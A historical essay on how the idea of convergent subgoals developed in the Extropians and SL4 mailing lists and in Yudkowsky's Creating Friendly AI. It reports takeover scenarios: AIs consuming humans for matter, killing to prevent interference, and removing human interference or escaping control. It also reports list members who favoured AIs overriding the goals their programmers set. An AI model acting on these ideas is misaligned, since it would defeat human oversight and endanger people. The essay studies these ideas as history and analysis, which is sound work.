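# Convergent Subgoals on the SL4 Mailing List and in Creating Friendly AI, 2000–2005

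## The mailing lists, the people and the vocabulary

In AI theory, a convergent subgoal is an intermediate goal that many different ultimate goals would lead to. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to run a hospital have different purposes, but both would do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Between 2000 and 2005, a small group of programmers and futurists argued about parts of this idea on two email lists, Extropians and SL4. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), one of the group, Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked out at nearly book length how one goal in an AI gives rise to others. Writers on AI risk usually trace the idea to two later papers, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012).

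### The Extropians list and SL4

The Extropians were technological optimists who gathered around Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles in 1987. They took their name from "extropy", the opposite of entropy, and looked forward to very long lives, expansion into space and machines far more capable than people. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. More and another graduate student set up the Extropy Institute to promote these ideas; one of the two founders recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that they had no money for it. Much of the movement's conversation took place on the institute's email list, which More said began in "1991 or 1992" in a June 1999 post, *Re: Nextropians*.

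The list was small, but a surprising number of its members became well known. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy of the messages, repeats Wikipedia's selection of them: the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, Wei Dai, Yudkowsky, and Bostrom. Bostrom, one of the two people who later gave the convergence idea its standard form, had therefore belonged to a list where others discussed parts of that idea. Those discussions could have influenced him, but his membership does not show that he read any particular thread.

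In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a narrower forum, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, for people who wanted to help bring about the singularity. He approved each subscription himself. The Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) defines the singularity as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, to 6 February 2000. According to a participant's memoir on the website LessWrong, *My recollection of how this all got started*, Yudkowsky split SL4 off from Extropians because he thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too far beyond what they already knew.

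SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock", which ranked people by how strange a technology they could contemplate calmly. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a short notice from the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler chaired, gave a rule of thumb for placing oneself on the scale: levels below one's own seem boring and levels above it look flaky. Readers tended to treat the scale as a measure of what excited them. Yudkowsky (2000) corrected this in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, writing that it measured what no longer shocked a person, so someone at level two should be able to think about galactic exploration "without turning a hair".

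Early posts covered varied topics. In March 2000 a subscriber forwarded a Washington Post article on Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might cause something like human extinction within two generations. Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small software company, replied in *Re: washington post article* with a proposal to extend human control of the universe through successive waves of automation while limiting the growth enough to preserve what is human. A year later the discussion had become more technical. Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed newcomers to recent SL4 threads on building a self-improving open-source AI. The LessWrong memoir describes artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as the largest topic among many wild ones.

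SL4 was never as open a forum as Extropians. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics over repeating the basics. The people were largely the same, however. According to SL4's chat page, its chat room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's, and many of the same people used both. An argument that began on one list could therefore continue on the other, so anyone tracing an idea has to read both archives.

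The archives of both lists can still be read. The Extropians archive covers 1996 to 2003, and Wei Dai put a copy online after he found that the original host blocked search engines. SL4 began on ONElist, a free commercial service, and later moved to its own site. By 2011 hardly anyone posted there. A long-time reader proposed closing the list, another saved a complete copy of the site, and the archive is now on Dai's website too, with the date of each message intact. The dates are useful for checking later accounts, such as LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, which places the founding of SL4 "around 2001", although the list had been running for about a year by then.

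### The Singularity Institute and *Creating Friendly AI*

In July 2000, five months after the first SL4 message, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gave him an organisation for pursuing the plan he had already published in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he sketched a complete path to greater-than-human intelligence and said he meant to spend his life making it real. According to a note added later, the founding of the institute made much of that text obsolete. He signed his list posts as the institute's research fellow.

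In September 2000 Yudkowsky was writing *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long paper on how to build such a mind, and told his readers that he would pause to write a small companion piece on how to make the mind benevolent. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he announced a first version of the companion piece after, by his count, eight months of work. It was 740 kilobytes long, while the whole paper it was meant to supplement was 360. He called this the "open commentary" version and asked people to read its list of frequently asked questions before sending objections, since he had already heard many of them.

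Several interim versions followed, numbered from 0.9, and the institute launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI*. The preface traces the list of questions to years of exchanges on mailing lists, so the document came partly from the discussions it later shaped.

The two tables of contents show some of what changed in those eight weeks. The April version already had headings for "Convergent subgoals" and "subgoal stomp", Yudkowsky's name for the failure in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve. It had no heading for the "cleanly causal" goal system, the design in which a subgoal is nothing more than a belief about what leads to what. In June this opened the chapter on design, ahead of everything else about goals. Yudkowsky may have had the idea earlier and kept it under another heading, but he had named convergent subgoals in print before he gave prominence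 to his general account of where subgoals come from.

### Goals, subgoals and Friendliness

A human example makes the vocabulary easier to grasp. If a woman drives to work to earn money, and she values money for itself, then earning money is her *supergoal*. Its value doesn't depend on any other goal, and everything else she does that morning is valuable to her because it serves that goal. Driving to work is a *subgoal*, since she would stay at home if the money arrived without the journey. Finding the car keys is a further subgoal, which serves the driving. When one goal directly serves another, it is the *child goal* and the goal it serves is the *parent goal*, so driving is the child of earning money and the parent of finding the keys.

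Each subgoal depends on a prediction. She drives because she expects driving to get her to the office and expects a day at the office to end in pay. If she hears on the radio that the office is shut, she no longer has a reason to drive, although her values haven't changed. If the train becomes faster, taking the train replaces driving. New facts can create or remove subgoals, but news about traffic gives her no reason to stop valuing money. Yudkowsky represented this dependence with a quantity he called desirability, which passes from a goal back to whatever is expected to bring it about.

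Yudkowsky gave the example of an imaginary planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road cars should drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, and both treat the matter as one of principle. Yet both want to minimise accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a count of accidents could settle the quarrel. Yudkowsky concluded that the designer of a traffic-control AI need not write in a rule about left or right, because the AI could work out the rule itself from the wish to minimise accidents and the evidence. This ability to derive subgoals appeals to AI designers, who cannot list in advance what to do in every situation. But an AI that works out its own subgoals may also arrive at some that its designer never thought of, which is a worry that runs through these texts.

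Yudkowsky proposed *Friendliness* as the goal at the top of the chain. He used "Friendly AI" for the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The word refers to behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly. It does not specify the system's internal workings, and it does not mean a copy of human friendship instincts. He summarised Friendliness as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but added that this summary was meant for human readers and would not serve as an instruction to a young AI. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, says in its summary of the 2001 document that Friendliness is the only supergoal, and that other motives, including self-improvement, are subgoals that take their value from it.

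A *seed AI* is an AI designed to understand and modify itself repeatedly, with each improved version better able to make the next improvement. An ordinary program's goals stay fixed until the programmer changes them, but a seed AI can change its own, which raises the question of whether it would keep them. Yudkowsky also thought that a seed AI might surpass human intelligence very quickly, so he refused to rely on any safeguard that worked only while the AI had limited intelligence or believed something false.

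### The later thesis and the kind of evidence

In the example above, the woman valued money for itself. Real commuters mostly want it for something else, such as paying rent, buying a boat or supporting a church. Their supergoals differ, but they all share the subgoal of earning money. According to the convergence thesis of Omohundro and Bostrom, artificial agents with widely different final goals will likewise tend to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own abilities and acquiring resources. The thesis applies to nearly all final goals, so it goes beyond the observation that some particular goal might have an alarming subgoal.

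Examples of the weaker kind were circulating by 2001. In the 2001 document Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic's scenario in which an AI with the task of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity on the way. This is an extreme form of resource acquisition, and it follows from a goal with no malice in it. But Yudkowsky brings it up to discuss definitions of Friendliness. He answers that the story alarms people only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that the outcome is unfriendly, and that an AI able to fully understand that judgement might need no compromises in its design. He does not ask there whether an AI with some other task would do the same, and a text has to address that question to count as an early statement of the thesis.

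The list posts are informal, often written within hours of the message they answer. Creating Friendly AI (2001) was not peer reviewed. The institute that Yudkowsky had founded published it, and the two endorsements at its front came from Drexler and from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who debated with Yudkowsky on SL4. These sources can show who held which view on what date, but not whether the view was right, and nobody involved had a machine on which to test it.

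Goertzel admitted, "All we are giving are heuristic arguments," in a message that survives because Yudkowsky (2002) quoted it in his reply, *Re: supergoal stability*. Goertzel compared the discussion to theories of the weather before meteorologists took chaos seriously, and expected the real study of goal systems to begin only once there were AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, arguing that a mind choosing how to improve itself is a different sort of thing from a storm. He offered no data, and none existed in 2002.

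## Mailing-list arguments about subgoals in 2000

In the autumn of 2000 Yudkowsky was urging others to distinguish supergoals from subgoals. Two years earlier he had asked how a mind could choose anything if it did not yet know what was worth doing. His answer, which he called an "interim goal system", includes an argument that one activity is worth pursuing whatever the final purpose turns out to be.

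### Interim goals, 1998–1999

Yudkowsky's *SITE*, the September 1998 announcement of an early version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, listed a section on interim goal systems and another called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The second title refers to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which the machines have built-in rules that they cannot break. Yudkowsky opposed such rules and argued against them on the Extropians list that same month. Michael Lorrey had proposed telling an AI to seek its own long-term rational self-interest, which he thought would leave it free and, if libertarian theory was right, would also protect everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the designers should not tell the AI anything. He called imposed goals "coercions" and warned that an AI built around something irrational would become irrational in unexpected ways. He accepted goals that the AI could reason its way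 to. He allowed that one proposed goal "might even pop up independently", though it would have to give way to any goal that the AI later found to have real value.

Yudkowsky still had to explain what would motivate the machine in the meantime. He had claimed that the logic of a goal system would produce goals whatever goals it began with, and Nick Bostrom had responded "What?!?" On 24 February 1999, Yudkowsky replied with a short derivation for a goal system that starts as a blank slate. Bostrom took part in at least one of these exchanges, thirteen years before his own paper on the subject.

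The derivation begins with two possibilities. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal is worth nothing. The machine does not know the probability of the first possibility, which can be called *p*. If every goal is worth nothing, all choices are equally good, so the second possibility adds nothing to either side of a comparison. The expected difference between two actions, A and B, is then

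*p* × (value of A − value of B) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

where the two values are those the actions would have if something did matter. As long as *p* is above zero, its size has no effect on which action comes out ahead. The machine can therefore act as if some goal G had value, without believing that it does and without knowing what G is.

The next step of the argument is that a general reasoner will have rules of thumb that apply to any goal. Yudkowsky's example was that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If the machine applies this rule to G, thinking about G acquires a positive value. He called the case trivial, but it gives a goal to a system that started with none.

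Yudkowsky's rule that thinking helps whatever G may be comes close to an argument that more intelligence serves any unknown goal, since becoming better at thinking would seem to help for the same reason. His plans for the real world also put intelligence first and the choice of purpose later. In *The Plan to Singularity*, the seed AI improves itself until it "can decide what to do next". In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) told general readers that humanity's role was to become its successors or create them.

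The argument has two weak points. The rule about thinking has to hold for every goal that G might be, but it could fail for some, such as a goal of leaving the universe undisturbed. It is also unclear why a machine with no goals would carry out the comparison or act on the result. The argument is about one reasoner who is unsure of its purpose, whereas the later convergence thesis is about many agents, each with a definite purpose. The two share a premise, since an activity that would help with every candidate goal would also help agents that already held those goals.

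Yudkowsky did not expect those agents to keep their different goals for long. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that an AI would act on interim goals up to some unknown level of intelligence, and that beyond it the AI would know of a goal with real value and act on that. He had no idea what that goal would be. He expected goals that programmers had simply imposed to fade as the AI redesigned itself, because they had no deeper justification that would bring them back. He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that such goals were certain to lose out past some point, at least in AIs that humans could design.

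In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky also asked whether a superintelligence would need atoms. If it did, and if it did not consider humans valuable, the result was "we're dead". This is closer to the later argument about resources than the blank-slate derivation is, because the conclusion does not depend on which goal the superintelligence has. But Yudkowsky left open whether it would need atoms, writing that he saw excellent arguments on both sides and that they changed from month to month.

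The reply to Bostrom raised another problem, which came up again in 2000 in a different form. Suppose programmers give an AI the initial goal of making humans happy. The AI knows they did this, and will use that knowledge to form its own estimate of how much human happiness matters. Yudkowsky thought this estimate would almost certainly differ slightly from the programmed priority, and he worried that the conflict could drive the AI insane. Bostrom had suggested giving superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value, which they could revise if they discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky could accept that, but he preferred to give the AI the knowledge it would need to work out the goals for itself. He expected it to learn caution the same way. An AI that understood that a bad change to its own code might shut it down, and that a bad change to its goals might be an unbounded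 catastrophe, would be careful without being told to.

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had moved part of the way towards Bostrom. He still held that an AI could run without any initial goals, but now thought designers could supply default goals in case life had no objective meaning. This allowed a goal chosen by humans at the top of the system. He wrote that his own goals had changed in the same way, which gave him some confidence that the arrangement would be stable in a machine. In January 2002 he called his questions and answers on the meaning of life "a bit obsolete" in the light of *Creating Friendly AI*.

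### The thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

The Extropians thread with this title began in early September 2000 and ran into October. A subscriber calling himself Zero Powers opened it by imagining himself in the AI's place. He said he would probably feel that lesser intelligences were exploiting him with their "puny, little problems" when he could be out exploring. Yudkowsky answered that Powers felt this way because evolution had made humans biased towards themselves and good at detecting cheats, and that a machine would have neither trait unless someone built it in. He argued that if all supergoals were ultimately arbitrary, which he took to be the default case, a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do".

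Hal Finney argued that before an AI became superintelligent, it would be a coding aid that needed direction, then as clever as a very dull person, then as clever as a genius. He thought the idea of a system choosing its own goals was contradictory, because choosing requires a ranking and a ranking is already a goal. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?" But Finney's argument counts against the blank-slate derivation, which was meant to obtain a ranking from logic and general knowledge alone, and Yudkowsky did not defend the derivation in this reply.

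Jason Joel Thompson then asked whether a superior intelligence would not detect and route around anything that limited its effectiveness, presumably including rules about being friendly. Yudkowsky said that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals:

> Past a certain level of intelligence, you can specify supergoals but not subgoals

Designers could tell the AI what to achieve, and it would use whatever method it thought would work. He stated this as a fact about intelligent systems without arguing for it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Subgoals depend on predictions, and an AI more intelligent than its designers will predict better than they do, so it will drop a prescribed method whenever it finds a better one. A designer who wants to rule out a method for moral reasons has to make those reasons part of the supergoal, for instance by making the AI want to avoid harming bystanders.

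The supergoal was also provisional. Powers asked what would keep an AI attached to Friendliness once it began to ask existential questions. Yudkowsky replied that if there was no objective morality, the questions had no answers and posed no threat, and if there was one, the AI would discard its initial goals anyway. He argued that noticing that nothing ultimately justified those goals would give the AI no reason to drop them, since it would need something better to replace them.

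Jon Reeves reversed the thread's question by asking why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since killing or enslaving billions of people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to do so. The danger under discussion was that a superintelligence would see no difference between humans and other matter, and would use them "for spare parts". Such an AI would need a use for matter but no ill will. Yudkowsky did not specify in his reply what the AI would be building.

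At the end of the month Emlyn, another subscriber, asked how curiosity could be a subgoal. Yudkowsky answered that a mind needs curiosity to think, learn and discover, and that it needs to do these things to become more efficient at manipulating reality, which lets it be Friendly more efficiently. Curiosity therefore needed no drive of its own. In the same message he defined subgoals as "regularities in plans", meaning states of the world that are reliably useful for reaching the state the AI wants. They could form a hierarchy, a network or a loop, depending on how the world worked.

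The next day, Eugene Leitl pointed out that the chain did not depend on Friendliness. Being more efficient at manipulating reality, he wrote, served the exact opposite just as well: "A totally impotent devil is not much of a devil." The earlier links still hold if the last one is replaced with hostility or almost anything else. This is the convergence argument for learning and general ability, but Leitl meant it as an objection. He wanted Yudkowsky to stop using the word "Friendly", which he said meant different things to different people.

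The same day Samantha Atkins, who signed herself "samantha", objected to making Friendliness the top-level goal. She argued that a mind with Friendliness as its most important goal would in most cases get itself killed, and that for most living things friendliness is "usually a subgoal to things like survival". Her observation about living things is sound, but Yudkowsky had already told Powers that evolved motives were a poor guide to artificial ones. He could also have answered her first point with the reasoning he had just used for curiosity. A destroyed AI cannot help anyone, so a Friendly AI has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for itself. This reasoning does not address Atkins's further doubt, which was that nobody had ever built a mind with a top-level goal or knew whether the goal would hold.

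Two weeks earlier, in another thread, Atkins had made a broader claim. She wrote that any intelligent system might rebel if it saw other intelligences with some control over it blocking its goals. She called this a logical response to conflict that did not require human evolution. Yudkowsky answered "Precisely." He said that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would remove their interference but not the humans themselves, because removing them would be a subgoal "stomping on a supergoal". He had in mind the "Sysop", a hypothetical superintelligence that would settle conflicts between other minds, and he expected it to invent nanotechnology and become independent of human interference. For the single subgoal of escaping control, Atkins's claim is about as general as the later thesis because it covers any intelligent system with goals, though she applied it only to systems that someone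 was obstructing.

Marvin Minsky made a similar point that autumn, at a Foresight Institute gathering where Yudkowsky spoke about Friendly AI. By Yudkowsky's account, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might wipe out humanity to prevent anyone from interfering. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and wrote that Minsky was still at the stage of subgoals stomping on supergoals. That diagnosis fits only if the AI has some higher goal that the killing violates. If solving the conjecture is its supergoal, the killing serves that goal, and the fault lies in what the designers asked for, not in the goal system.

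On 1 October another subscriber, whose name is missing from the archived message, argued that an AI should have a single top-level goal. Ideally, the AI would judge any change in the world by whether the new state ranked higher under that goal than the old one. The subscriber wrote that people use subgoals, such as going to work to earn money, only because they are not clever enough to consider their highest goals directly. An AI might or might not plan with subgoals, but it should ideally behave as if it had considered every possible action and chosen the best. Two top-level goals would build in contradictions, the subscriber argued, though a single goal could have parts, such as maximising one quantity as long as another stays above a minimum. "Make people happy" was far too vague, because the AI needed a procedure that could rank any state of the world. An AI that met this ideal would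 never give a subgoal more weight than its usefulness to the top-level goal justified.

### The first puzzle in "Frontiers of Friendly AI"

By 24 September, Yudkowsky had complained that after weeks of discussion nobody was even bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. On 28 September he posted two puzzles as examples of the kind of question he would regard as valid. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, set the first in the middle and late stages of a seed AI's development. The second was about getting an AI to accept changes to its goals.

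1. The AI treats every task, including chess, rewriting a piece of code and improving itself, as a subgoal of some other subgoal, in a chain that ends at Friendliness. The program does not store subgoals as separate objects. They are stopping points that its plans often pass through on the way to the supergoal.
2. Most tasks go the same way whatever the supergoal is. The best strategy in chess is the same for a friendly player and a hostile one.
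3. The AI therefore builds up learned complexity around its subgoals. It builds up almost none around Friendliness, or around the links from Friendliness to self-enhancement "or some other standard subgoal".
4. The top of the chain stays "crystalline and brittle" while the rest of the mind grows richer.
5. Later, superintelligent versions of the AI inherit this lopsided mind. Is it likely that they will give priority to the subgoals?

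The phrase "standard subgoal" implies that Yudkowsky already had a familiar set of subgoals in mind, including self-enhancement. It is less clear whether they were standard for any AI or only for a Friendly one, since the links he describes all start from Friendliness. The second step does not settle this, because it is only the claim that a friendly and a hostile AI would play chess the same way, not that both would want to play. The convergence thesis requires the stronger claim that agents with different purposes would adopt the same subgoals.

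The puzzle also depends on a step that Yudkowsky left as a question. The ideal machine of the 1 October message would never confuse how much it knows about a task with how important the task is, but a real one might. If each version of the AI designs the next, and judges what matters by how much of the existing mind is devoted to it, self-improvement could come to look like the purpose and Friendliness like a leftover line of code. People do something similar when they keep defending a procedure after everyone has forgotten what it was for. Earlier that month Yudkowsky had written that a "crystalline" system of low-level goal objects could easily be dangerous. In the puzzle, the danger comes from the one part of the system that is still crystalline.

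He ruled out "ad-hoc patches" because nobody could think of a patch for every problem in advance. An answer had to be a basic feature of the AI's architecture or of the way its programmers worked.

Dan Fabulich replied about two hours later. He agreed that later versions would probably put the subgoals first, and called this "a feature, not a bug". He wanted the AI to work out goals for itself, and if it concluded that the meaning of life was X, then X had to be able to overwrite whatever the programmers had put at the top. He hoped the AI would keep Friendliness in mind while it pursued its true goal, the truth. This is close to Yudkowsky's own position in 1998, but Fabulich was describing an AI that discovers a better goal. The AI in the puzzle has learned nothing about what is worth doing and has only had more practice at chess and programming. If its priorities shift for that reason,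 the shift is no evidence that the new ones are better.

### Parallel discussion on SL4

The longer messages about subgoals in September 2000 were on the Extropians list, but SL4 had its own discussion. In October, Yudkowsky mentioned that he and Ben Goertzel had traded comments on SL4 about Friendly AI. They had put off a fuller debate until Yudkowsky could read the new documents on Webmind, Goertzel's AI system, and Goertzel could read the unpublished section on Friendliness. Goertzel was thinking of an AI whose intelligence grew slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky expected a very rapid rise and hoped Goertzel would at least agree to design for one.

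In December, Yudkowsky argued in an SL4 thread titled "When Subgoals Attack" that if a small process inside a larger mind, such as one that manages computing resources, disagrees with the mind as a whole, the rational course is to let the matter go. Gordon Worley (2000) quoted the argument the next day in *Hive mind Friendliness*. Ignoring the disagreement loses a tiny amount of Friendliness compared with the best outcome, while starting a civil war loses a huge amount. The process also has reason to defer because both are pursuing the same Friendliness, and the larger mind is supposed to be smarter, so it probably understands that aim better.

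The calculation works only while the small process still measures outcomes by Friendliness. The September puzzle was whether parts of the AI would keep doing so after long development had enriched everything except the top of the chain. This argument assumes that they would. Worley instead asked how Friendly a hive mind could be if its members kept separate identities and quarrelled. He wondered whether its conflicts would matter to outsiders if it thought fast enough to settle them in a few seconds.

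Yudkowsky said in September that he would post his solution to the first puzzle "in a bit", once others had tried it, but he does not seem to have posted one on either list that year. His message of 30 September, which said that subgoals have no independent desirability, only restated the design that the puzzle starts from. When he announced the long paper on Friendly AI in April 2001, he listed subgoal stomps among its subjects and told the list, "The answer to your question IS here."

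## How Creating Friendly AI derives subgoals from a supergoal

On the mailing lists in 2000, Yudkowsky insisted that a subgoal gets all its value from the supergoal it serves, but he did not explain how much value it gets or when it loses that value. He worked out both in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), first in a short chapter on goal systems in general and then in his proposed design for a Friendly AI.

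### Goals and predictions

A thermostat that turns on the heating at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74 keeps a room close to 73, although the number 73 may not appear anywhere in its program. Yudkowsky called this goal-oriented behaviour, meaning behaviour that pushes the world towards a particular state. A mind does this using two mental images, one of the world as it is and one of the world as it should be, and chooses actions that it predicts will lead from the first to the second. He expected any real-world AI to work this way. In theory, an AI could always choose the option that came first alphabetically, but its actions would cancel each other out, and if it could modify itself, it would soon destroy its own mind.

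Every choice depends on a prediction, so a goal alone does not determine what a mind will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a sponge. A mind that wants a wet sponge and knows that water makes things wet puts the sponge in water. A mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes things wet sets the sponge on fire. A mind that wants a burnt sponge but believes that water burns things also puts the sponge in water, so an observer could not tell its goal from the first mind's. If the second mind learns from the result that fire does not make things wet, it will use water next time, though its goal is still a wet sponge.

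Yudkowsky later clarified the distinction between supergoals and subgoals in his November 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He would give his sister penicillin to save her life, but not if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish to save her therefore depends on the consequences in one sense, yet he does not want her to live merely as a means to something else. He described the decision system mathematically, treating terminal values (supergoals) and instrumental values (subgoals) as separate types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts one into the other. The 2001 glossary already called the difference "a distinction in kind".

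### The arithmetic of desirability

In what Yudkowsky called a *causal goal system*, B inherits desirability from A if the AI predicts that B will lead to A. B keeps that desirability only while A stays desirable and the AI still makes that prediction.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI deciding whether to do A. It estimates that doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing A is worth 8.94, so it chooses A. Because the AI would get 8.94 anyway, it gains only the difference, 14.81, which Yudkowsky called the total desirability of A. If some event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E becomes a child goal of A, with a desirability of 83 per cent of 14.81, or 12.29.

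He explained the rule in words and numbers. As a formula it is

value of E = (*p* − *q*) × (value of doing A − value of not doing A),

where *p* is the probability of A if E happens and *q* is the probability of A if E does not happen. In the example *q* is zero, because nothing else would bring A about. If A had a 20 per cent chance of happening without E, then E would be worth only 63 per cent of 14.81, or 9.33. Yudkowsky made the same point when he discussed evidence for causes: an event inherits desirability only if the AI believes that it makes the desired result more likely than it would otherwise be. A rooster's crow reliably precedes sunrise, but an AI that wanted the sun up would have no reason to make a rooster crow.

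The example then supposes that one of the goals A serves becomes less valuable, so that doing A is now worth 19. Not doing A is still worth 8.94, so A's total desirability falls to 10.06. The value of E therefore falls to 8.35, even though the AI still thinks E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A. If the value of doing A fell to 8.94 or below, E would be worth nothing, however reliably it led to A.

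Yudkowsky did not expect a mind to track desirability in this form. Humans have a qualitative feel for how probable or desirable something is, because tracking desirability to four significant figures would take too much neural effort. A computer might track it to nineteen decimal places, but he saw no obvious way that this would make it more intelligent. He also warned that the boxes in his diagrams were not data structures. A box labelled "Goal B" might stand for a whole complex of memories and experiences, and he said the diagram resembled the AI's thoughts about as much as a flowchart resembles a programmer's mind.

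Desirability usually passes down a chain of goals, but not always. The woman in the earlier example drives to the office because being there normally leads to pay. Driving there on a Sunday also gets her to the office, but never gets her paid. Someone who multiplied the probabilities along the chain would conclude that the Sunday drive was nearly as good as the Monday one. Yudkowsky described a general case in which most instances of C lead to B and most instances of B lead to A, yet no instance of C leads to A. B then inherits desirability from A, but C inherits none from B, because desirability follows the prediction, and a good reasoner would not predict that C leads to A or would quickly correct that prediction. To apply the formula, the AI has to estimate how likely A is given C itself, and it cannot always get this by combining the two links.

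### Why subgoals are only a shortcut

Yudkowsky called subgoals "cached" intermediate states between decisions and supergoals. A computer caches a result when it stores it to avoid working it out again, as a web browser does with pages it has already downloaded. With enough computing power, an AI could do without subgoals altogether and predict, for each possible action, how far that action would fulfil the supergoal. This is the ideal that a subscriber had described on the Extropians list in October 2000. Yudkowsky stated it as a calculation with two parts:

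- The value of a possible state of the world is the sum, over all the supergoals, of how far that state fulfils each supergoal multiplied by how desirable the supergoal is.
- The value of an action is the sum, over all the states it might produce, of the probability of each state multiplied by its value.

The AI then takes the action with the highest value. The calculation does not involve subgoals, and no real machine could carry it out for any interesting problem. In chess, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, searched enormous numbers of moves without dividing the game into subgoals as a human player would. But it could not follow every position to a win or a loss, so it estimated the value of positions by counting pieces and checking for strategic features. The pieces have no value of their own, since the only supergoal in chess is winning. Counting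 them is an easily computed substitute for an answer that the machine could not compute.

Subgoals work as shortcuts because the world has regularities, and a mind can often solve one part of a problem separately from the rest. A driver can think about how to get through a door without considering her whole career. Even when one subgoal interferes with another, representing the conflict takes less effort than examining every possible combination of actions.

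Subgoals change with one another as well as with the facts, since achieving one may make another pointless or harmful. Yudkowsky described child goals that disappear when they lose their parent goal, move to a different parent, or end up with two. A new parent can also change how the AI should achieve the subgoal. If the woman drives to the office to start work, she has to arrive on time, but if she is only collecting a coat, she can arrive any time before the building closes. Yudkowsky pointed out that getting into the car has become a reflex for a real commuter, who has to think of it as a subgoal again only if something goes wrong, such as losing her keys.

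Some rules of thumb apply to almost every plan and can look like goals in their own right. Yudkowsky's example was leaving for the airport half an hour early. A person with this habit does it even on days when the extra half-hour looks like a waste. This is partly because no one can foresee everything that might go wrong, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal, and partly because arriving early wastes thirty minutes, while arriving late can mean losing the ticket and a whole day. The habit helps on average, so a causal system can treat it as a subgoal even though it sometimes contradicts the calculation for a particular day.

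A cached value can go out of date, and an AI that acted on it would pursue something that no longer served its purpose. This is one cause of the failures that Yudkowsky called subgoal stomps. He proposed that the AI recheck the whole chain of parent goals before any major action, which he thought fast hardware could do easily. If the check took too much computation, the AI could approximate it, as long as it treated an outdated value as a malfunction and not as a new goal.

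### From Friendliness to self-improvement

Self-improvement is Yudkowsky's main example of a subgoal that the AI derives from Friendliness, and the derivation has two steps:

1. The AI wants Friendliness in the future as well as now. It predicts that a more effective AI would achieve more of it, provided that this AI was Friendly. A future Friendly AI is therefore desirable.
2. The AI predicts that improving itself will lead to a more effective future AI. If that future AI is also Friendly, self-improvement brings about the desirable thing in the first step, and so it becomes desirable too.

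Because of the condition about Friendliness, this argument does not support every kind of self-improvement. A change to the AI's code might make it far more capable while damaging its wish to help people. The AI would then be more effective but not Friendly, so the change would be like the Sunday drive, which gets the woman to the office without getting her paid. The general links between improvement, effectiveness and benefit to people would still hold in most cases, but this change would inherit no desirability from them.

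Yudkowsky did not put numbers on the condition, but suppose an upgrade would let the AI do 100 units of additional good if it remained Friendly and would cause 1,000 units of harm if it did not. The upgrade is worth making only if the chance of remaining Friendly is above about 91 per cent. A greater possible harm would require a higher chance. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason to examine each change before making it. The derivation therefore gives the AI a motive for caution as well as growth, if it can estimate that chance well.

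The programmers might want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself and little of it helping the people nearby. Yudkowsky told them to ask themselves why they wanted this and to give the AI their reason, which was that a more powerful Friendly AI would benefit humanity later. He called it an incorrect "hack" to make self-improvement a second supergoal with greater weight than Friendliness. Given the programmers' reason, the AI would get most of its motivation from future Friendliness and would work mostly on itself or, in a commercial product, on its users' requests. It would still pay some attention to being Friendly in the present, partly to learn from direct experience what Friendliness involves.

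Yudkowsky concluded from this that programmers should never turn one of their own subgoals into a supergoal for the AI. The chain of reasons in the AI's goal system should match the chain in the programmers' minds. If matching them seems impossible, he argued, either the AI lacks some necessary part of goal-directed thought or the programmers have not fully worked out their own motives. Turning a subgoal such as self-improvement into a supergoal would preserve the behaviour for a while, but the AI would then keep improving itself even when this helped no one.

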